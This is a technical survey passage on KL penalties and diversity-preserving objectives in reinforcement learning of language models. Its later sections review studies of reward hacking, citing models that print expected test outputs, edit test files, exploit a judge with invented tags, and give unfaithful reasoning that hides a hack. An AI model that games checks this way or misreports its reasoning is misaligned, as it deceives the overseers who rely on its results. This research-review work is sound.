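The evidence for resetting the reference concerns accuracy. With ARMOR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replacing the anchor's source every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak scores than never replacing it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, replacing it at every step brought quick early gains but later instability, and the best results came from freezing it after 110 or 180 steps. These tests concern anchors, not a KL penalty, but they suggest why developers prefer a recent reference. Huang, Wu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty tied to the original base model, the version that would protect that model's relative weights, and performance deteriorated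 rapidly.

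## Which objectives specify how to spread probability over correct answers?

Some newer methods specify how to spread probability over correct answers, instead of leaving it to the update rule. The main targets are the reference model's own proportions and equal weights. Training may not reach the target. On ModeBench, replaying stored solutions preserved far more variety than UCPO, although both methods target equal weights.

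The table gives the ideal policy for each target in the running example, where the reference writes A twice as often as B.

| Target | A | B | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference conditioned on success | 0.667 | 0.333 | α-DPG |
| Equal weights for all correct answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | UCPO, inverse probability scaling |
| Equal weights for the solutions found in training | 0.5, or 1 if B never appears | 0.5, or 0 if it never appears | Re:Max |
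| The previous policy's proportions | Depends on earlier updates | Depends on earlier updates | LAD |
| Correctness alone | Any share | The rest | MaxRL |

### Keeping the reference's proportions

The simplest way to keep the reference model's proportions is rejection sampling, which trains a model on the reference's correct outputs. But the reference rarely succeeds on hard problems, and a model can overfit a fixed pool of examples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) instead samples from the current policy and reweights the samples to match the same target.

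Let π\* be the reference conditioned on success. Their method, α-DPG, minimises an α-divergence between the policy and π\*:

$$D_\alpha(\pi, \pi_*) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_*(y)^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes the forward KL, KL(π\*, π), and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL. The reverse KL is infinite for any policy that can still make a mistake, so α has to stay below 1. Each sampled output gets the weight

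$$\min\left(\left(\frac{\pi_*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\ 10\right)$$

and its advantage is this weight minus the average weight of the other samples for the prompt. Wrong outputs always get −1. To calculate π\*, the trainer divides the reference's probability for a correct output by the reference's success rate. It estimates that rate from the policy's own samples, only four per prompt. Using 128 samples from the reference instead gave no clear benefit.

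Suppose training has drifted to the policy that the softmax gradient reaches at 90 per cent success, where A has probability 0.782 and B has 0.118. The table shows the weights before subtracting 1, and how the exact update would affect the ratio of A to B if each output had its own logit.

| α | A | B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.82 | 0 | Falls |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 2.18 | 0 | Falls |
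| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 | Rises |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Rises |

Every α in the table has the same ideal policy, so α wouldn't matter if the model could represent that policy and training reached it. In practice, α determines how much weight training gives to the mix of correct answers while the policy still makes mistakes. At α = 0.999, the weights are almost the same as the plain reward, and the ratio starts to fall only when mistakes are very rare. Kruszewski and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether α matters mainly because it changes the path of training or because it changes the best policy the model can represent.

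α-DPG has one clear advantage over GRPO: a group of only correct answers can still teach the policy something, because A and B get different weights. But the policy still has to sample B, and the cap of 10 weakens the correction for very rare answers. At α = 0, the cap applies once B's probability falls below about 3 per cent. The method also needs the reference's probability for each correct sample, so it doesn't avoid the cost of a reference model.

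Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language where a computer checks every step of a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
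| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |

At α = 0.9, the prover kept most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and nearly all of the untrained model's coverage. At α = 0.999, its score with 256 attempts fell to 81.5, close to that of Dr. GRPO. Coverage was highest at α = 0.25, where the prover solved only four more problems than the untrained model.

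Another method gives a bonus to correct proofs that the policy considers unlikely. It scored 67.7 with one attempt and 86.0 with 256, about the same as α-DPG at 0.9, although it doesn't target the reference's proportions. The comparison isn't exact, because this method used larger groups and a small KL penalty, but it suggests developers can get this trade-off without matching the reference. Kruszewski and colleagues also measured the variety of proof steps and lemmas, which generally rose with coverage. They didn't measure whether the trained prover kept the reference's proportions among correct proofs.

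### UCPO's penalty on uneven weights

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, aims for equal weights. If *q* is the policy's distribution among correct answers and *u* is the uniform distribution over them, the objective is

$$\log p - \tau\,\text{KL}(u, q)$$

The first term rewards success and the second penalises uneven weights on the correct answers. For any positive τ, the only optimum is a policy that is always right and gives every correct answer equal probability. In the example, A and B each get probability one half.

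The gradient of this objective gives each correct answer a weight of (1 − τ)*q* + τ*u*. UCPO estimates the τ*u* term by weighting each correct sample by the inverse of its probability. It then divides the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct samples among them according to the combined weights.

That last step matters more than it seems. With one logit per output, the gradient of the stated objective changes the log-ratio of A to B at a rate of

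$$(1 - \tau - p)\,\big(q(A) - q(B)\big)$$

With τ = 0.2, A would pull further ahead until the success rate reached 80 per cent, and the ratio would then start to fall. But GRPO's advantages shrink as failures become rarer, and UCPO's correction shrinks with them. If wrong outputs keep their usual GRPO advantage and groups are large, the log-ratio instead changes in proportion to

$$(1 - \tau)\,\big(q(A) - q(B)\big)$$

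which is positive whenever A is ahead. At τ = 0.2, UCPO would therefore slow the drift by 20 per cent without ever reversing it. Once every answer in a group is correct, UCPO has nothing to redistribute.

Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO without a reference penalty on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using about 10,000 competition problems. They averaged the scores over five sets of mathematics problems.

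| Model | GRPO, one attempt | UCPO, one attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO improved coverage on all three models and noticeably reduced single-attempt accuracy on only one. The team also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that were absent from the other correct answers to the same problem. The average was 18.2 per cent with GRPO, 21.5 per cent with UCPO and 15.4 per cent with an ordinary entropy bonus. This is better evidence about variety among correct answers than pass@64, although two answers can use different expressions and still follow the same method.

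### Probability in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues go further than UCPO by dividing an outcome's reward by its probability. This cancels the extra reinforcement that common outcomes normally get. With one logit per outcome, exact training changes each logit at a rate of

$$r(i) - \pi(i)\sum_k r(k)$$

The probabilities stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so A and B each end up with probability one half. The log-ratio of A to B changes at a rate of −2(π(A) − π(B)), so A's lead over B shrinks from the start.

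In practice, they estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and pass the scaled rewards to GRPO. Suppose a group of 16 contains 12 As, two Bs and two wrong outputs. Each A gets a reward of 16/12, or 1.33, each B gets 8, and the group mean is 2. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is −0.67 for each A, 6 for each B and −2 for each wrong output. The update therefore pushes A's probability down even though A is correct. The method treats any frequency below a set minimum as equal to that minimum, which stops very rare outcomes from dominating.

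*FlowRL* (2025) describes a related method that trains the policy to match a distribution defined by the rewards, instead of maximising the average reward. The method's average scores on mathematics benchmarks were 10.0 per cent higher than GRPO's and 5.1 per cent higher than PPO's. A target proportional to the reward alone would make A and B equally likely, while one that also included the reference's probability as a factor would keep A twice as likely as B.

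Sinha and colleagues compared the three methods on HypoSpace, a set of problems with known lists of valid answers. In its three tasks, a model proposes causal graphs that fit experimental results, block structures that match a view from above, or Boolean expressions that fit observations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on each task and measured the percentage of valid answers that its samples covered.

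| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are the largest gains in coverage over GRPO that any of the methods achieved. All three runs used a KL penalty, so the results don't show what scaling does at β = 0. Coverage also rises with accuracy, so it doesn't measure evenness directly. The causal-graph figure comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency. The worst three, which all used groups of four, scored 17.6. In a group of four, any outcome that appears has a frequency of at least 25 per cent.

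There is reason for some caution about the FlowRL results. On a separate grid task, FlowRL and GRPO were equally far from the target distribution, to two significant figures, on both grids. Either FlowRL gives no benefit in that setting or the version tested there wasn't working well.

### Replaying stored solutions

UCPO and inverse probability scaling can reinforce B only when the policy samples it. Mode replay, which d'Aliberti and colleagues compared with a KL penalty, avoids this by storing the first correct example of each solution, up to 16 per prompt. At each step, the trainer takes the stored examples for one prompt, rotating through the prompts, and adds the loss

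$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\log \pi(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

where 𝓑 is the set of stored solutions, e_c is the example of solution *c*, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. The team calls the method Re:Dr when they add this loss to Dr. GRPO, and Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL.

Ignoring length, if A and B are both stored, replay raises B's logit at a rate proportional to ½ − π(B), so the push is strongest when B has almost disappeared. If B never appeared in training, replay can't raise its probability. Equal weights in the loss also don't guarantee equal probabilities in the trained policy, because one text represents every way of writing a solution.

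Several variants help explain why replay works. The table gives averages over ModeBench's five tasks for Qwen2.5-0.5B. PCMD is again the chance that two correct answers to a prompt differ.

| Training | PCMD | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.004 | 0.444 |
| With replay of successes as often as they occurred | 0.133 | 0.583 |
| With replay of one solution per prompt | 0.218 | 0.707 |
| With replay of every solution found (Re:Dr) | 0.372 | 0.796 |

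The third row is surprising because storing a single solution per prompt produced more than half of the gain in variety, even though it doesn't train the policy to use several solutions for a prompt. This may be because prompts share the network's weights. If the stored solutions differ in kind from prompt to prompt, replaying them may stop the model from using the same kind everywhere.

The second row comes from RLEP, a method that differs from Re:Dr in several ways, so the team also ran Re:Dr with only the weighting changed. Equal weights still helped the model, which found 0.32 more solutions beyond the first in eight attempts than it did with weights based on how often each solution had appeared. Pass@8 was about the same.

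### The comparison on ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained the same model with several competing methods, using five random seeds per task. GAPO gives more reward to solutions that are rare in the current group, much like inverse probability scaling. SetPO rewards an output for adding to the group's variety of meaning.

| Method | Gain in average PCMD over Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|
| Re:Max | 0.320 |
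| GAPO | 0.225 |
| SetPO | 0.066 |
| UCPO | At most 0.020 |
| MaxRL without replay | At most 0.020 |

Re:Max did best on average, and GAPO did best on PantryPlan, where it raised PCMD by 0.653. The team didn't tune the competing methods for ModeBench, so their exact ranking could change with tuning. The team didn't test inverse probability scaling itself, but GAPO's results suggest that balancing solutions within a group can work without any storage.

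UCPO's small gain fits the analysis above. On graph colouring and PantryPlan, only 12 to 14 per cent of Dr. GRPO's groups contained both right and wrong answers. If UCPO's groups were similar, it had nothing to redistribute in the other groups. More groups are mixed on difficult mathematics, which could explain why UCPO's results there were more encouraging.

Replay doesn't help on every task. With Qwen2.5-7B, Re:Max raised PCMD on graph colouring from MaxRL's 0.055 to 0.353 but lowered it slightly on PantryPlan, from 0.384 to 0.348. These results come from one training run per task and method.

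### LAD and differential smoothing

Lochab and colleagues describe two other methods that affect the relative probabilities of correct answers. LAD, by Li and Li, uses an f-divergence to preserve the *previous* policy's proportions. If every update did this exactly, A would stay twice as likely as B, because training starts from the reference policy. But any drift in one update would become part of the next update's target, as it does when the reference is reset.

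Differential smoothing, by Gai and colleagues, addresses training with a KL penalty, which they find can exaggerate the reference's imbalances among correct answers. It uses the log-probability of each whole response to counteract this. A simple version would subtract γ times the log-probability from the reward of each correct answer. Combined with a reverse KL penalty of strength β, this gives an ideal ratio of A to B of

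$$2^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

When γ = 0, the ratio is 2, the same as in the reference. It falls to about 1.4 when γ = β and approaches 1 as γ grows. This smoothing would let developers choose a target between the reference's proportions and equal weights.

### MaxRL changes the weight of prompts

Unlike these methods, MaxRL gives correct answers more weight when few of the answers to a prompt are correct, regardless of how many of the correct ones use the same solution. In a group with a success rate of r̄, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1/r̄ − 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If two answers out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 7, compared with 0.875 under Dr. GRPO. If 14 are correct, the figures are 0.143 and 0.125.

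A and B always get the same advantage. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, for one prompt in the softmax model, the average MaxRL update points in the same direction as the Dr. GRPO update and differs only in length. A would therefore still be 6.6 times as likely as B when the success rate reaches 90 per cent.

MaxRL can still improve pass@k, because it gives more weight to hard prompts. On AMC23, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 87.5 to 76.7 per cent, while one run of MaxRL reached 85.0 per cent. But on ModeBench, MaxRL hardly increased PCMD, which pass@k doesn't measure.

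### What counts as one solution?

A uniform distribution over correct answers depends on which outputs count as the same solution. Suppose a model can write the factoring solution in three ways and the completing-the-square solution in one. Equal weights over texts would give factoring 75 per cent of the correct answers, while equal weights over methods would give it 50 per cent. Conditioning the reference model on success doesn't require this choice, because it keeps the model's own proportions. If the reference model uses factoring for two thirds of its correct answers, factoring keeps that share however many ways there are to write it.

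Each method handles this differently:

- **UCPO** is based on a theory about reasoning strategies, but its weights use the probabilities of individual responses. For long responses, these can differ enormously for trivial reasons. If two 1,000-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, the first is about 290,000 times as likely as the second. If the trainer uses these probabilities directly, nearly all of the uniform part of the weight goes to the least likely response in the group.
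- **Inverse probability scaling** counts outcomes, so it needs outcomes that repeat. If every long response counted as its own outcome, all would have the same frequency in the group and the scaling would do nothing. In their grid task with two destinations, Sinha and colleagues counted destinations, not routes. The agent kept using both destinations about equally, but settled on a few routes to each.
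- **Replay** needs a checker that can tell solutions apart. When the checker only compares final answers, every correct derivation counts as the same solution and storage holds one example per problem. On four sets of mathematics problems, adding replay to MaxRL changed pass@32 by at most 3.3 percentage points, sometimes for the worse.

### Choosing a target

The reference model's proportions are a reasonable default when nobody can define a solution, and they keep gibberish with a correct final answer rare. But they also preserve accidents of the training data. The reference model may assign factoring a higher probability because textbooks use it more often, not because it is better for the problem.

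Equal weights make more sense for someone who wants to search for many solutions or expects some to stop working. Lochab and colleagues prove that equal weights are best in the worst case. If one of A and B might fail, an even split keeps at least half of the policy's success, the two-to-one policy keeps at least a third, and the A-only policy may keep none. The argument is weaker if the risks are known. If A has a 10 per cent chance of failing and B has a 20 per cent chance, always using A keeps 90 per cent of the success on average, while an even split keeps 85 per cent.

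d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a practical version of this by removing one option from each task, such as an ingredient or a colour. Given four answers that had been correct before the change, at least one still worked 20 percentage points more often with Re:Dr than with Dr. GRPO on graph colouring. On their equation-solving task, where both models nearly always used one solution, the difference was only 0.1 points.

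Equal weighting also gives a costly or risky solution the same weight as a good one if both pass the checker. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that having more solutions isn't always better. If the difference matters, it should probably be part of the reward.

There is a strong case for concentrating probability when a user needs only one good answer. If the policy's attempts at A succeed 95 per cent of the time and its attempts at B 90 per cent, always choosing A succeeds more often than any mixture. A consistent method can also make the output easier to read and check. Replay improved both variety and accuracy on ModeBench, but the Lean experiment found a trade-off between them. With one attempt per problem, Dr. GRPO solved 70 per cent and α-DPG at α = 0.25 solved 62 per cent. With 256 attempts and a checker to pick out the valid proofs, Dr. GRPO solved 162 of the 200 problems and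 α-DPG solved 177.

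## Can a model trained without the penalty be seen as its reference conditioned on success?

A model trained without the penalty generally can't be seen as its reference conditioned on success. With the penalty, the ideal policy is close to the reference conditioned on success, so a shortcut that fools the checker should stay as rare among accepted answers as it was in the reference. Without it, the shortcut can become rarer or displace the other accepted answers, depending on the update rule, the other prompts and chance. The few experiments that vary the penalty and measure reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend, suggest that the penalty helps in some settings and not in others.

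### Training as an update on evidence

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the penalised optimum has the same form, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the measure of fit to the evidence.

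The smaller β is, the stronger the evidence that the output passed. Conditioning on success is the limit as β approaches zero, where the observation is what *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls "absolute truth".

On this reading, training is variational inference, a search for the policy closest to the updated distribution among those the network can represent. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from approximating it. A penalised model can therefore differ from the prediction because the target was wrong or because training didn't reach it. As earlier sections showed, the second failure is common when β is small.

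They also argue that maximising reward without the penalty inevitably collapses the model onto a few outputs, but the objective doesn't require this when many correct outputs earn the same reward.

If the Bayesian reading held without the penalty, a developer could predict roughly what the trained model would do, including which shortcuts it would take, by sampling from the reference and discarding the failures.

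### A shortcut that starts 100 times rarer

Suppose the reference model solves a programming task properly in 10 per cent of attempts. In another 0.1 per cent, it writes a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, and the checker accepts these programs as well as the proper solutions.

Conditioning on success keeps the shortcut at 1 in 101 accepted answers, but it removes the failed attempts, so the shortcut's overall rate rises about tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. An increase in hacking after training therefore does not by itself refute the Bayesian reading. On a harder task, where proper solutions made up only 0.01 per cent of attempts and the shortcut still 0.1 per cent, the conditioned model would use the shortcut 91 per cent of the time.

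The table shows what else could happen on the original task. The softmax rows assume exact gradients, one logit per output and a single wrong output. In the last three rows, the shortcut gets a reward of 1.05 instead of 1, perhaps because it is shorter.

| Case | Shortcut's share of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| Reference conditioned on success | 1.0% |
| Softmax gradient, 90% success | 0.11% |
| Softmax gradient, 99% success | 0.03% |
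| Optimum at β = 0.04, shortcut earns 1.05 | 3.4% |
| Optimum at β = 0.01, shortcut earns 1.05 | 60% |
| Optimum at β = 0, shortcut earns 1.05 | 100% |

With equal rewards, the softmax gradient makes the shortcut rarer than conditioning would. Sampling usually helps remove it too, since most groups of 16 responses would not contain it. But in about 1 group in 300, the shortcut would appear and the proper solution would not. GRPO would then give the shortcut an advantage of 3.9 and lower the probability of every other response in the group. A few such groups early in training could make the shortcut more likely than the proper solution.

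A small reward advantage matters more, because once β is below about 0.011, a bonus of 0.05 makes the shortcut the more common answer at the optimum. Dropping the penalty removes the guarantee that equally rewarded answers keep their relative shares from the reference, but it doesn't determine which way those shares will move.

### The other prompts matter too

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the prediction in a setting small enough to calculate every probability. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications, each with 100 possible answers. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of checker errors fixed.

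Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer made up about 13 per cent of the total probability of accepted answers on an average prompt. Conditioning on success would leave that share unchanged. The table shows how much the share changed, in percentage points, after training without the penalty, averaged over ten seeds.

| Training | Each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
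|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The +2.8 is within its margin of error, and the ten runs it comes from ended with shares from 2 to 56 per cent. The other results clearly differ from what conditioning would give, some above it and some below.

This happens because the prompts share weights. Training on a prompt where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on the other prompts, while training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts sharing the wrong answer no longer made much difference. In their simplified analysis, the influence of other prompts makes a wrong answer more likely if the proportion of prompts on which it is accepted exceeds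 the policy's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so this influence can make the same wrong answer more likely at first and less likely later. Other influences were about as large, so this rule is only a rough guide.

A language model's shortcuts may work the same way. A model that prints the expected outputs for one task will fail other tasks, but a model that edits the test file can pass all of them. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why studies of larger models disagree, although nobody has measured it in those models.

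*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment with β = 0, compared training on the original tests for 250 short Python tasks with training on a separate set of extra tests, using five seeds for each. Li and colleagues report that the share of wrong programs among accepted ones did not grow within tasks, and that the base model already wrote the same wrong programs. These results fit the conditioning prediction, even without the penalty.

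*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a hack in which the model tampers with files. Li and colleagues cite it as a case where reinforcement learning amplified hacking that the model had learned from a small amount of earlier training data. When the hacking examples were removed from that data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. This shows that a shortcut's starting probability matters, but it would matter under both conditioning and softmax dynamics.

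### Does the penalty reduce reward hacking?

The most striking result in the penalty's favour comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). They trained two Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and scored their answers with either a rule that compared final answers or a small language model as judge. The judge saw the right answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on test problems, in per cent.

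| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without the penalty, models learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented most of the damage in the larger model, but that comparison used only one run per setting. In the smaller model, the penalty's gain of 3.5 points was less than the standard deviation across seeds in the runs without it. With the rule instead of the judge, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger one's.

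The last row shows that a model can resist reward hacking without being kept close to the reference. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, which favours policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all four settings.

The penalty had much less effect on tasks with a known loophole. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the model not to use them. Every model learned to hack with at least two of the three values of β tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

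This doesn't contradict the Bayesian reading. The team had chosen problems that the models solved less than 2 per cent of the time. If a model cheated more often than it succeeded honestly, conditioning on a passed test would produce mostly cheating, and the penalty would preserve the reference's ratio of cheating to honest solutions.

Li and colleagues found a case where this made the penalty harmful. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training without the penalty almost eliminated the wrong answers and reached 97.8 per cent true accuracy. Raising β to 0.3 returned the wrong answers to their original share and lowered true accuracy to 82.1 per cent. Even if the penalised policy had always passed the checker, its true accuracy would have been only about 87 per cent, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the wrong answers it kept.

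*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, in tests with a learned reward model, raising β controlled how far the policy moved but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a related limit for checkers. If two answers both pass, the training record is the same whichever one is correct, so no method that uses only this record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. The paper proposes having someone label some of the accepted answers.

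Where the penalty applies also matters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in the model's predictions on the prompt's tokens, but not on the response's. This kept the rate of reward hacking below 3 per cent on three tasks, while standard training produced rates of up to 100 per cent. Because the method doesn't directly limit the response, it doesn't aim for the reference conditioned on success either.

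### Readable reasoning

Developers sometimes keep the penalty so that a model's written reasoning stays readable. The best controlled evidence is about faithfulness rather than readability, and it shows that the penalty made models that hacked less likely to mention the hack in their reasoning.

In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated their experiment on Olmo 3 32B with three seeds, changing only the penalty. The model learned to hack with and without the penalty, but its reasoning was consistently less faithful with it. The model would appear to attempt the problem honestly and then submit a hack. Qwen2.5 32B's reasoning was already often unfaithful without the penalty, and the penalty raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent.

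The model could find these hacks without reasoning about them, so the reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The penalty then pulled the reasoning back towards the reference's usual style, that of an honest attempt. This is the effect of a token-by-token penalty described earlier. Full conditioning would instead keep faithful reasoning as common among the hacks as it is when the reference hacks.

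Golechha and colleagues tested this explanation by penalising only the final code. Unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the effect unexplained. Removing the penalty also had a drawback, since models that described their hacks openly behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment.

The closest experiment on readability concerns short sentences. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn event descriptions into English. The checker accepted either of two phrasings, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". They tried β = 0 and 0.04 with four length penalties, using three seeds for each combination.

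At β = 0 with no length penalty, the share of short phrasings ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across seeds. A model that behaved like its reference conditioned on success would have produced about the same share with every seed. This is direct evidence that chance can determine which of several equally rewarded answers training favours in a real language model.

At β = 0, every run with a length penalty settled almost entirely on the short form. At β = 0.04, the shift was more gradual, as the Bayesian reading would suggest. For phrasings that differ by one token, the three positive length penalties should multiply the short form's odds by 1.3, 2.1 and 12. Clark and colleagues think such pressure could make models' writing harder to follow, but they did not test how well readers understood these sentences.

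No published experiments seem to vary β and measure how often reasoning mixes languages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages even though its training included a small KL penalty, so a penalty alone doesn't prevent the mixing. DeepSeek addressed the problem with a separate reward for keeping to one language.

### Is staying near the reference enough?

Lambert and *RL's Razor* give reasons to expect that a model trained on its own samples will stay fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same KL divergence. Dropping the penalty may therefore make little practical difference.

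Dymetman takes the opposite view, because at β = 0 the objective doesn't include the base model. Any closeness to the base model must come from the training process, so it could change with the optimiser or the learning rate. Li and colleagues' results support this concern. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 prompts, tripling the learning rate turned a negligible average change into a 60-point rise.

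Both sides can be right, because overall closeness depends little on rare answers. In the programming example, always passing the checker while keeping the reference's proportions among accepted answers requires a KL divergence of 2.29. Making the shortcut ten times as common, so that it accounts for 10 per cent of accepted answers, adds only 0.15. A model could count as close to its reference by this measure and still have a serious hacking problem.

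The conditioned reference is still a useful baseline for finding such a problem if developers compare the models prompt by prompt. Training raises the success rate most on prompts that the reference usually failed, and hacks may be more common among the accepted answers to those prompts. In the multiplication experiment, this would raise the share of hacks pooled across all prompts by 5.7 percentage points, even if the share on each prompt stayed the same.
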